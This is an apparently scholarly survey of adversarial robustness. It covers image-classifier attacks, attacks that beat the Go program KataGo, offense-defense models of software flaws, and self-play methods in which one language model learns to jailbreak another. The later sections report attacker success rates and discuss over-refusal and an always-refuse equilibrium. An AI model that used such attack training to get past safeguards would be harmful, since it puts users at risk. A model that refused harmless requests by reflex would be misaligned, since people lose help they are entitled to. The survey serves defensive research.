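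Now let an attacker shift every measurement by up to $\epsilon$. The attacker can lower the score for the correct class by $\epsilon$ times the total size of the template's entries. A template made from one example is mostly noise, so its entries have a typical size of $\sigma$ and the attack can lower the score by about $\epsilon\sigma d$. The pattern itself contributes only about $d$, so the attack wins if $\epsilon\sigma$ is much above 1. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which makes the defender safe once

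$$\frac{\epsilon\sigma d}{\sqrt{n}} \lesssim d, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \gtrsim \epsilon^2\sigma^2 \propto \epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Schmidt and colleagues proved that about this many examples are enough. They also proved that any learning method given fewer than a constant times $\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples has an error under attack close to one half, so no method can do much better. For a fixed $\epsilon$, learning robustly from images with 16 times as many pixels takes about four times as many examples, while ordinary learning still takes one.

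The defender has this disadvantage regardless of who moves second, because the attack in the proof makes the same change to every example of a class and never adapts to the classifier. Co-training doesn't remove the disadvantage either, because the attacker's altered copies of the training examples contain no new information about $\theta$, no matter how many it generates.

How much more data a robust classifier needs depends on the kind of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every measurement is either +1 or −1. A classifier that adds up weighted measurements still needs far more data to withstand attacks. But if the classifier first rounds each measurement to +1 or −1, it erases any shift smaller than 1, and a single example is enough again. This may explain why researchers had more success with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in nearly pure black and white. Robust classifiers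 reached about 90% accuracy under attack on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, a robust classifier scored about 87% without an attack but 47% under attack. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), which restates the $\sqrt{d}$ result, adds that robust models can need more parameters as well as more data.

### When robustness costs accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case in which even infinite data can't remove the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Each input has one strong feature that matches its class 95% of the time. It also has many weak features, for example 10,000, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.03 for class A and −0.03 for class B. One weak feature alone barely helps identify the class, but the average of all of them identifies it more than 99% of the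 time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can make the weak features of one class look like those of the other.

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. To be more accurate on unattacked examples, it has to follow the weak features when they disagree with the strong one. But an attacked member of A, with A's strong feature and B's weak ones, looks the same as an unattacked member of B whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The classifier has to label both the same way, so if it labels the member of B correctly, it gets the attacked member of A wrong.

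If the strong feature is right with probability $q$, and the classifier gets at most a fraction $\delta$ of ordinary inputs wrong, its accuracy under attack is at most

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\,\delta$$

At $q = 0.95$ this is $19\delta$. A classifier with 96% ordinary accuracy can therefore score at most 76% under attack, and one with 99% at most 19%.

Early experiments seemed to fit the theorem. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) cites a comparison of 18 image-network designs in which the more accurate ones were more vulnerable. But Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies only where no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. If the strong feature were always right, the conflict would disappear. They also found that adversarial training can raise ordinary accuracy when examples are scarce, especially on MNIST, because the attacks then add useful variety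 to the training data.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into ordinary mistakes and "boundary" errors, which are inputs it classifies correctly but that a small change would push into the wrong class. Their training method, TRADES, lets the designer choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up to reduce boundary errors. It won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions.

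Defenders outside image classification also have to keep their systems useful. A chatbot has to answer harmless requests, and a repaired program has to keep running. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines, and failures like that make organisations slow to install repairs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that defenders in critical sectors struggle to adopt AI tools without standard ways to check their quality, while attackers have no such constraint. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), AI can also waste defenders' time by writing, in seconds, a plausible but false report of a flaw that a human expert may need hours or days to check.

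### What the defender controls

Defenders have advantages that a symmetrical training game can leave out. They choose the software, network connections and everyone's permissions, and can keep the most dangerous functions offline. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses*, for instance, the attacker could change its own web pages and pop-ups, but not the user's task, the agent's weights or the defence.

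Defenders can also inspect their own systems in full. A company can run a large AI model over a gigabyte of its private code, but an intruder who tried this, or sent the code elsewhere for analysis, would risk detection. The advantage is smaller for open-source software, which anyone can download and search. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* points out that defenders can also share what they find, so one AI system's discovery can quickly protect everyone who uses the affected program.

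But this access helps defenders only if they use it. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who led the offensive hacking team at the US National Security Agency, as saying that the team took the time to know a network better than the people who designed and secured it.

The developer's most valuable advantage may be the chance to look for flaws before attackers can. If the developer fixes a flaw before release, it never puts users at risk, because an attacker who finds it later has no vulnerable copies to attack.

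### A program with 100 flaws

A simple model shows how much these advantages matter. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability $p$, independently of each other. On average, the attacker finds $100p(1-p)$ flaws that the defender misses.

| Chance of finding each flaw | Flaws known only to the attacker, on average | Chance the attacker holds at least one | Usable flaws if half of the shared finds stay unrepaired |
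|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9% | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | over 99.9% | 37.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | over 99.9% | 49.5 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% | 50 |

Both sides always have equal skill here, but improving both equally can help either one. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.5 helps the attacker, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 undoes that gain. The average number of private flaws can also make the defender look safer than it is. At $p = 0.99$ the attacker's average is only about one, but it still has a 63% chance of holding at least one. Reducing that chance to about 10% requires $p = 0.999$.

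However, the attacker finds no unrepaired flaws if both sides use the same tool, it finds the same flaws every time, and the defender runs it first and repairs everything it finds before release. This is true whether the tool catches 10% of the flaws or 99%. Partial overlap also helps the defender. If there is an 80% chance that the attacker's search for a given flaw repeats the defender's result, the attacker's average at $p = 0.5$ falls from 25 to 5.

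The essay *Vulnerabilities and exploits* argues that two sides using the same AI model on the same code would probably find many of the same flaws. Attackers can try to avoid this overlap, and they already look for code that defenders' fuzzers don't reach. A defender who runs the tool first has only a temporary head start. If a new version finds ten more flaws, the defender has to run that version first as well, so early access to new models matters.

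Slow repair can cancel the benefit of better tools. If a fraction $u$ of the flaws that both sides have found stays unrepaired, the attacker can use an average of

$$100p(1-p) + 100p^2u$$

When $p$ is 0.1, the two sides share only one find on average, so slow repair hardly matters. When $p$ is 0.9, they share 81, and it matters more than anything else. When $u$ is one half or more, the attacker's total never falls as the tools improve, as the table's last column shows.

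The defender's position can be even worse than this, because publishing a patch can alert attackers to flaws they hadn't found. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* warns that attackers can start exploiting a flaw once its patch is public, while hospitals and utilities are still working out which systems to update.

Lohn and Jackson combined earlier measurements of patching and attack development to estimate the size of this window. For flaws disclosed before a patch exists, the share of systems open to attack peaks at 41% after 55 days and is still 8.5% after a year. Writing patches instantly would help only a little, because most of the delay comes from installing them. Installing them five times faster would help much more.

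### Whether more investment eventually favours defence

The 100-flaw model is a special case of one by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*. If the program has $N$ flaws, and the attacker and defender spend enough effort to find $A$ and $D$ of them (neither more than $N$), the attacker's average number of private flaws is

$$A\,\frac{N-D}{N}$$

When both sides invest more, the attacker benefits first by finding flaws the defender has missed. As investment keeps growing, the defender benefits because eventually no missed flaws remain. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. They expect it wherever fully covering a weak point makes it safe, the defender can eventually afford to cover every point, the defender is safe overall once every point is safe, and the attacker can still find gaps at lower levels of spending.

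Eric Rescorla argued earlier that defensive searching achieves very little, because attackers rarely find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this when investment is low. In the 100-flaw model at $p = 0.1$, the defender's search reduces the attacker's stock of flaws only from 10 to 9. They disagree with Rescorla about what happens when both sides search far more thoroughly.

That depends partly on whether flaws run out. In Lohn and Jackson's model, the rate of discovery falls over time as $t^{-\alpha}$. Simple fuzzers had an $\alpha$ between 2 and 4, so they nearly stopped finding new flaws within months. For people in bug bounty programs, which pay outsiders to report flaws, $\alpha$ was about 0.4. At that rate, ten times as much searching finds about four times as many flaws, and the model sets no limit on the total. Lohn and Jackson acknowledge that the real number must be finite,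 but a creative searcher might not approach it for many years.

More recent evidence gives defenders some hope. In April 2026, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reported that the Firefox browser team had fixed 271 flaws found by an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. An elite human researcher could have found any of them, and Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite". *Vulnerabilities and exploits* estimates that Mythos and earlier methods have probably found 70 to 80% of the severe flaws in the code they reviewed, but calls this a best guess. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees that the technology favours defenders, if they can produce patches and get them to users quickly.

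Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, dispute that assumption for most organisations. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many firms have been safe mainly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, and cheap AI attackers would remove that protection. Only organisations that invest benefit from the curve Garfinkel and Dafoe describe.

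Murphy and Stone also point out that software keeps changing, and that even repairs can add flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has a single round and no new flaws, and they are optimistic about the long run only if defenders find flaws faster than developers add them. Mozilla similarly worries that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand.

For language models, a different example from Garfinkel and Dafoe may be a better guide. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor works 90% of the time, ten missiles produce one hit on average and 100 produce ten. In this case, scaling up both sides equally always helps the attacker, because the defender never covers every path. A chatbot that blocks a fixed share of an almost unlimited variety of prompts is in a similar position. Its developer can avoid this by making the share that gets through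 fall faster than the number of attempts grows, or by blocking whole classes of attack at once.

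## Experiments with image classifiers and Go programs

Researchers have tested whether training can block whole classes of attack on image classifiers and on programs that play the board game Go. Both settings have fixed rules. Attackers may change each pixel of an image only slightly, and they may play only legal moves against a Go program, so anyone can check whether an attack was allowed and whether it worked.

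### Training a classifier against a search

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, whose small colour photographs fall into ten classes, such as cats and ships. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. The attacker may shift each value by up to 8, usually too little for a person to notice. For each training image, the procedure is:

1. Shift every colour value by a random amount within the limit.
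2. For each value, work out whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and move it by 2 in that direction.
3. If a value is now more than 8 away from the original, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every value has had seven moves.
5. Adjust the network's weights to make it more likely to label the altered image correctly.

The strength of the attack affected what the networks learned. When Mądry and colleagues used an attack that required less computation and made one large move, the network learned to handle that narrow set of altered images but had no resistance to the full search. Small networks trained against the full search learned nothing useful and gave every image the same label.

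The hardened network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 50.0% against the seven-step search and 45.8% against a 20-step version. Mądry and colleagues also started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it reached a similar loss almost every time. They conjectured that no other attack relying on the direction in which the loss rises would do much better.

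That conjecture has held up fairly well. The standard test is now AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that AutoAttack typically lowers accuracy only about one point more than a 40-step search does.

Because this attacker doesn't learn, these experiments mostly measure the defender's gains. But one result suggests that hardening can help attackers too. Mądry and colleagues tested attackers who couldn't see the defender and had to develop their attacks on another network. Attacks developed on an ordinary network barely affected the hardened one, which kept an accuracy of 86.0%. Attacks developed on a separately trained hardened copy cut its accuracy to 64.2%. A developer who publishes a hardened model therefore also helps attackers develop better attacks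 on similar models.

### The remaining gap

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed entries through 2024 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and found that the highest accuracy under attack was 75.28%. The model with that score labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. Since 2017, the error rate of the best hardened networks under attack has fallen from 54% to 25%, even though RobustBench's test, AutoAttack, is slightly harder than the one Mądry and colleagues used.

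But the best ordinary classifier scores 99.5% on unaltered images, so the hardened model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. Not all of that difference comes from the hardening. The leaderboard's 98 models for this test average 12.0 points below the best ordinary classifier on unaltered images. When Bunzel compares each model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar design, the gap is only 7.6 points.

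Much of the recent progress came from scale. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% under attack by training a large network on 300 million synthetic photographs, about 6,000 times as many as CIFAR-10's own training set. (The leaderboard's top entry uses the same network design and a method from *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals after training.) To find out how far scaling could go, they trained over 200 combinations of networks and datasets. With ideal synthetic images, their formula for the loss is

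$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow, but $E$ remains. It corresponds to a ceiling of about 90% accuracy under attack. Matching human performance, which they put at about the same level, would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. Their best model used a little over $10^{21}$.

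Part of this gap came from a flaw in the test. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered images, out of 10,000, that their best model got wrong. With some help from GPT-4, they judged 727 of these invalid because the attack had left no clear object or had made the image look like something else. Excluding those raises the model's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. If people would have labelled all the other images correctly, their average score on the full test would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Three people are a very small sample, and the attacks targeted the network rather than them, but a perfect defender probably still couldn't score 100% on this test.

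The invalid images also show a gain for the attacker. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work that found that attacks built against hardened networks fool people more easily. A network that responds to the same features people do is harder to trick with meaningless changes, but an attacker who searches for its weaknesses may find changes that also mislead people.

### When the attack changes

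Training against one kind of change gives limited protection against others. Mądry and colleagues' networks did at least as well against changes smaller than those in training. But on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, accuracy fell sharply when changes slightly exceeded the training limit. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten hardened CIFAR-10 classifiers against several kinds of change and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 points.

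An attacker outside the laboratory has no reason to stay within the limit of 8. A developer can train against more kinds of change, but has to think of them first. This problem doesn't arise in Go, because the rules define every move an attacker can make.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones, which are also taken by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program when these studies began, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human. Before each move, it looks ahead through possible continuations, and the amount of search is measured in visits, the number of positions it examines.

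Self-play trains a program against opponents that are trying to win, yet KataGo, a Go program trained this way, still lost to programs trained solely to beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained these attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo, letting them query its network but not see its weights. The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without look-ahead, and its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's.

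Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result. The attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they trained a new attacker against the patched program, it exploited a much more serious weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture.

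This attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is already well beyond human strength. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where KataGo can take more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

Yet the attacker was a poor Go player, and amateurs could beat it. An overall skill rating would not have shown that it had learned to exploit one weakness, or that this knowledge was useful beyond its training partner. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never faced. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the attacker's game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

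### Three attempts to fix KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, after which the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. The first was co-training repeated over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained until it stopped improving against the latest attacker, and the attacker then trained against the new KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's games were against the attacker, and the rest were ordinary self-play to preserve its skill. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board by combining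 information from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

The table gives the attackers' win rates at three levels of search by the defender, with blanks where there is no summary figure. The final column compares the training compute of the two programs, including the cost of the earlier versions they started from. (Its first entry is 10% rather than 14% because Tseng and colleagues' estimate of KataGo's compute is higher.)

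| Defence | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's compute relative to defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | | 97% | | 10% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | New non-ring attack | 91% | | | 6% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | | 75% | 56% | 9% |
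| Nine rounds | Last attacker in the sequence | | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | New attacker, from an early non-ring version | 81% | 4% | | 5% |
| Nine rounds | New attacker, from the original ring attack | 91% | 5% | | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | | | 78% | 467% |

None of the defences held. The practice positions did stop the attacks they came from. After KataGo's developer added positions from the two attackers of December 2023, the first one's win rate fell from 91% to 0% and the second's from 65% to 3%. But another attacker then beat the updated program with a larger ring, after only 293 GPU-days of further training. (A GPU-day here is one day's work by one V100 chip.)

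The transformer result rules out one explanation, that the weakness comes from convolutional networks processing rings only piece by piece. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never reach a position that exposes a mistake they all share.

### Who gained from the nine rounds

Both sides improved during the co-training run. At 16 visits or more, each new KataGo could usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all earlier ones, and each new attacker did well against older versions of KataGo. A cross-play table from this run alone would suggest that both sides progressed steadily.

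The two new attackers, which had never faced the intermediate versions, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, where KataGo is still superhuman. One was winning over 60% at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days, less compute than the original attacker had needed to learn to beat the undefended program. At 4,096 visits, however, the new attackers won only 4% and 5%, compared with 97% for the original attacker against the undefended program, even though one of them had used slightly more compute than the original. At this higher visit count, KataGo had therefore gained a lot of protection against new attackers, but much less against the last attacker in the sequence, which had trained against every version along the way and still won 59%.

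Those low win rates may also make KataGo look more robust than it is. The original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found the ring attack, so an attacker that seems stuck may still succeed with more training. Tseng and colleagues couldn't predict how much more training an attacker would need.

The compute figures can support either side. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to stop known attacks took 282 GPU-days, while training attackers to find new ones took 5,114, about 18 times as much. But the shares in the table make attacking look like it takes little compute, because the defender's total includes KataGo's original training in how to play Go. Of the final defender's 28,296 GPU-days, 21,681 came before any hardening. The remaining 6,615 went to the nine rounds of defence and the attackers it trained against. The new attacker that took less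 compute to train used 1,401 GPU-days, which is 5% of the defender's total but 21% of the compute used for hardening. This attacker still had the advantage at low search, but a smaller one than the table suggests.

Hardening also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With the same amount of search, the final version lost 66% of its games to the undefended program it came from. In principle, Go has no trade-off between ordinary and robust play, since a perfect player would beat everyone. The decline must therefore come from the training method or the limits of the network, and a better method might avoid it.

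### Later tests

A different network design may help with the ring attack. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers, which cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24%. They measured this on 24 games by the original attacker. Training KataGo on practice positions had also stopped that attacker, so a harder test is an attacker trained against the new design.

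Wang and colleagues suggested that training against a population of opponents, as AlphaStar did, might produce more robust agents than self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared such methods in a two-player game by freezing each trained agent and training a new attacker against it until the attacker stopped improving. Agents trained with league training or policy-space response oracles were generally harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent. But the new attackers eventually won more than half their games against every agent, so no agent was close to a Nash equilibrium.

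Dedicated attackers can beat skilled programs in competitive Pokémon battles as well as in Go. *VGC-Bench* (2025) describes an agent that won games against a player who had qualified for the world championships. When the researchers trained new attackers against their four strongest agents, each attacker won nearly every game after 3 million training steps. Strong human players could also learn to beat the best agent after enough games in a row.

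### When competition teaches both sides

Competition can also teach both sides skills that neither had at the start. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps, rewarding them only for hiding or seeking well, not for using tools. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers then learned to use ramps to get over the obstacles. Baker and colleagues identified six phases of strategy, each of which pressured the other team to adapt.

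To measure skill outside the game, the researchers used separate tests to compare the agents with others that had no earlier training or had trained through intrinsic motivation, which rewards exploration instead of victory. They concluded that competition led to behaviour centred on more human-relevant skills than intrinsic motivation did. But the tests didn't compare hiders with seekers, so they can't show which role gained more.

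The defender's task is also much easier in hide-and-seek than in security. The hiders only had to handle the seekers they were training against. No new seeker trained for months against a frozen team of hiders, as the attackers did against KataGo, and the hiders might well have lost if one had. Both sides can become much more capable while the defender remains easy for a determined new attacker to exploit.

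### Applying the results to language and software

Tseng and colleagues argue that robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than almost anywhere else, because the attacker has few possible moves, the program is far better than any human, and even a novice can learn to stop the ring attack. If training can't make a Go program robust, they expect robustness to be even harder to achieve in open-ended tasks. Wang and colleagues are more cautious and acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable.

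These experiments can be measured cleanly because they have exact rules, which language lacks. A Go program either wins or loses, so a computer can play a thousand games and count the results. Changes to an image can be capped at 8 colour values out of 255, but no similar limit separates a disguised harmful request from a different request. Someone has to judge what the attacker asked for and whether the answer was harmful. Even with the exact limit on CIFAR-10, about 7% of the altered test images no longer clearly matched their labels. Chatbot tests can contain the same kind of error, and it may be harder to spot.

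The rules also limit the defender. KataGo can't refuse to play a suspicious opponent, and in these tests it couldn't learn during a match or ban someone who had already played it a million times. A company that runs a chatbot can do all three, unless it has released the weights.

Software developers can remove a flaw altogether. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. That one rule ended the attack completely, while nearly a year and a half of training on examples did not end the ring attack. They could write the rule because they knew exactly which move was the mistake. No one has written such a rule for the ring attack or for most of the ways a chatbot can go wrong.

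## Small-scale co-training of language models

Developers can't write such rules for chatbots, so they train the chatbots on examples of attacks. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups published methods in which a second language model keeps producing new attacks and learns from the results. These experiments are small. Most of the models have between 3 and 14 billion weights, and a run of Self-RedTeam, Liu and colleagues' method, takes two to four hours on four GPUs.

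Four other methods change parts of Self-RedTeam. AdvGame, by Paulus and colleagues, gives each role its own model and new rewards. *MAGIC*, by Wen, He and colleagues (2026), also separates the roles but keeps most of Self-RedTeam's rewards, and it adds supervised training for the attacker before the game begins. AdvGRPO, from *Learning to Attack and Defend*, first trains the attacker against a frozen model. Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play (ABS), by La Malfa and colleagues, keeps Self-RedTeam's rewards but trains a separate adapter for each role, which is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves while its original weights stay fixed.

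| Method | Weights | What earns the attacker reward | Attacker's preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One model for both roles | The opposite of the defender's score, plus small bonuses | None |
| AdvGame | Two models | A helpful reply to a harmful request, or a deflection of a harmless one | None |
| MAGIC | Two models | The opposite of the defender's score, plus a format bonus | Supervised examples of 20 kinds of rewriting |
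| AdvGRPO | Two adapters | A harmful, on-topic reply, and a prompt that keeps the original aim | Training against a frozen GPT-4.1 |
| ABS | Two adapters on one frozen model | Same as Self-RedTeam | None |

### One round of Self-RedTeam

In each round of Self-RedTeam, the attacker rewrites a seed request, the defender answers it and a judge labels the result. Half the seeds are harmful and half are harmless, and the two kinds often look alike. A harmful seed might ask for a program that deletes government files, and a harmless one for a program that reads public government files. Half the seeds of each kind go straight to the defender, so it also practises on requests the attacker hasn't rewritten. The attacker and defender both reason in private before they write, and each earns a bonus for keeping that reasoning separate from its output. The attacker earns another bonus if its rewrite is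 still the same kind of request as the seed.

The program compares each reward with the average for that role before adjusting the shared weights. Liu and colleagues found that separate averages were critical, because one model has to learn from two opposite signals.

The main reward has two parts. Wen and colleagues, who use almost the same rule, set their sizes at 1 and 0.5. The defender gains 1 for a safe reply and loses 1 for a harmful one. It also gains 0.5 for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and loses 0.5 for doing the reverse. The totals are:

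| Defender's reply | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe answer | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmful answer | −1.5 | −0.5 |

On an even mix of harmful and harmless requests, a defender that refuses everything averages 1.0, while a perfect one averages 1.5. The harmless requests therefore penalise blanket refusal, but it still earns two thirds of the maximum. Refusing a harmless request earns 1 point less than answering it, while complying with a harmful request earns 3 points less than refusing. A defender that must either comply fully or refuse should therefore comply only when it is at least 75% sure that the request is harmless.

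Over-refusal did appear in practice. Without private reasoning, Liu and colleagues' Llama model answered only 52.8% of harmless prompts written to look suspicious. The full method, which includes private reasoning and some ordinary supervised examples, raised this to 93.6%.

Self-play without the supervised examples cut the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a general instruction-following test from 36.9% to 21.0%. Adding the examples restored the score to 38.1% but raised the rate of harmful answers on WildGuardTest from 5.4% to 8.0%.

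### What each role gained

All five groups trained a defender from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and tested it on WildGuardTest. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful reply before and after training. The attacker results are harder to compare because most of the groups had no score for the untrained attacker. HarmBench and WildJailbreak are public sets of harmful requests.

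| Method | Defender, before → after | Attacker, before → after | Gain measured from a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 30.3% → 17.9% | Diversity only: 17.8% higher than when training against a frozen defender | Defender only |
| AdvGame | 38.6% → 1.2% | No baseline → 55.6% against untrained Qwen2.5-7B (HarmBench, ten attempts) | Defender only |
| MAGIC | 36.5% → 2.3% | 37.3% → 58.0% against untrained Qwen2.5-7B (WildJailbreak, one attempt) | Both roles |
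| AdvGRPO | 23.7% → 2.0% | 29.0% → 69.5% against GPT-4.1 (HarmBench), from training without a learning defender | Defender only, for co-training |
| ABS | 27.9% → 16.9% | No baseline → 24% against untrained Qwen2.5-7B (100 harmful requests) | Defender only |

Every defender improved, and three other groups confirmed the gain for Self-RedTeam's 7-billion-parameter model. They found that it had cut harmful replies by 30 to 43%, in line with the 41% that Liu and colleagues reported.

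However, the final scores are a poor way to rank the methods. The same untrained model scored from 23.7% to 38.6%, probably because the groups used different judges and rules for counting harm. The first abstract of *Learning to Attack and Defend*, from June 2026, claimed that its defenders outperformed the baselines. The October version claims only "competitive safety" and takes AdvGame's scores from Paulus and colleagues' own tests, where the untrained model had a worse starting score.

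Wen and colleagues are the only group to put both roles on one scale. They gave 600 harmful requests to an untrained attacker and a trained one, had each rewrite every request once, and sent the results to an untrained defender and a trained one. The attack success rates were:

| | Untrained defender | Trained defender |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained attacker** | 37.3% | 10.5% |
| **Trained attacker** | 58.0% | 9.0% |

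The defender gained more than the attacker in both percentage points and log-odds, whether the opponent was trained or untrained. Against untrained opponents, the attacker gained 21 percentage points (0.84 in log-odds) and the defender gained 27 (1.62). Against trained opponents, the defender gained 49 points (2.64) and the attacker did not gain. The attacker's drop from 10.5% to 9.0% was only nine requests, which could easily be chance.

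The attacker still improved against other developers' models. Its success rate rose by 11 points against a Llama model, 17 against a Mistral model and 7 against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It did not improve against the defender it trained with, although *MAGIC*'s plain-language summary states that both sides improve.

The defender's advantage also looks smaller against attackers it wasn't trained against. The defender had trained against this particular attacker, and the comparison doesn't include a new attacker trained against the frozen defender, the method that beat KataGo. Established attack methods had success rates well above 9%. PAIR, in which a language model revises its prompt after each failure, succeeded on 25.3% of HarmBench requests, down from 44.4% before training. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of strategies, succeeded on 54.7%, down from 75.0%. In a test of longer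 conversations, at least one of ten strategies worked for 85.4% of requests, down from 94.9%.

### The attacker as a product

AdvGame's attacker is also useful outside the game. It writes ten prompts for each request without searching for weaknesses in the target, and an attack counts as a success if any of the ten works. Against the original Qwen2.5-7B, it succeeded on 55.6% of HarmBench requests, while three established methods that do search for weaknesses in the target scored between 45.0% and 61.6%. Against Self-RedTeam's version of Qwen, which it had not encountered in training, it succeeded on 40.9%, slightly more than any of the three. Paulus and colleagues conclude that the attacker is a general-purpose red-teamer, meaning that developers can use it to look for weaknesses in other models.

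The AdvGame paper adds that its attacker can probe arbitrary models, which goes further than this test supports. The version trained for Llama succeeded on 34.4% of requests against the original Llama model, a lower rate than all three established methods. The targets were also all versions of the two models that AdvGame's defenders started from. MAGIC's results on four model families are better evidence that an attacker's skill carries over to other models. As with MAGIC, the attacker did badly against the defender it trained with, succeeding on only 11.3% of requests with Qwen and 9.7% with Llama.

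An attacker can become this useful by training against an opponent that doesn't learn. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports training attackers for 200 steps against a frozen GPT-4.1. The strongest, a 14-billion-parameter model allowed up to five turns of conversation, raised its success rate on HarmBench from 60% to 91%. It also succeeded on 82 to 89% of requests against three models it hadn't seen in training. A Llama model whose refusals had merely been removed succeeded only 14% of the time. Attacking well therefore takes training, but the training can use little compute and doesn't produce a better defender.

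### A defender that always refuses

Liu and colleagues proved that Self-RedTeam's defender would be safe at a Nash equilibrium, but La Malfa and colleagues point out that it could also be useless there.

In the idealised game, a refusal earns exactly 0 whatever the prompt. Suppose the attacker sends only prompts for which no answer can earn more than 0, such as plainly malicious ones. A defender that refuses everything then cannot earn more by replying differently. The attacker cannot gain by changing its prompts either, because the defender would refuse those too, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

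An ideal defender, which refuses malicious requests and helps with all others, also earns 0, because the attacker's best strategy is still to send only malicious prompts. It therefore scores no better than the previous defender, which would refuse to help with a recipe.

Self-RedTeam's actual training guards against the always-refuse equilibrium because the attacker can't choose to send only malicious prompts. Half the seeds are harmless, and the attacker earns a bonus for keeping them harmless. La Malfa and colleagues leave the seeds out of their analysis. With MAGIC's reward sizes, always refusing would be the defender's best choice only if the attacker disguised requests so well that the defender was never 75% sure one was harmless. The equilibrium is therefore a gap in the theorem but a less serious problem for the training.

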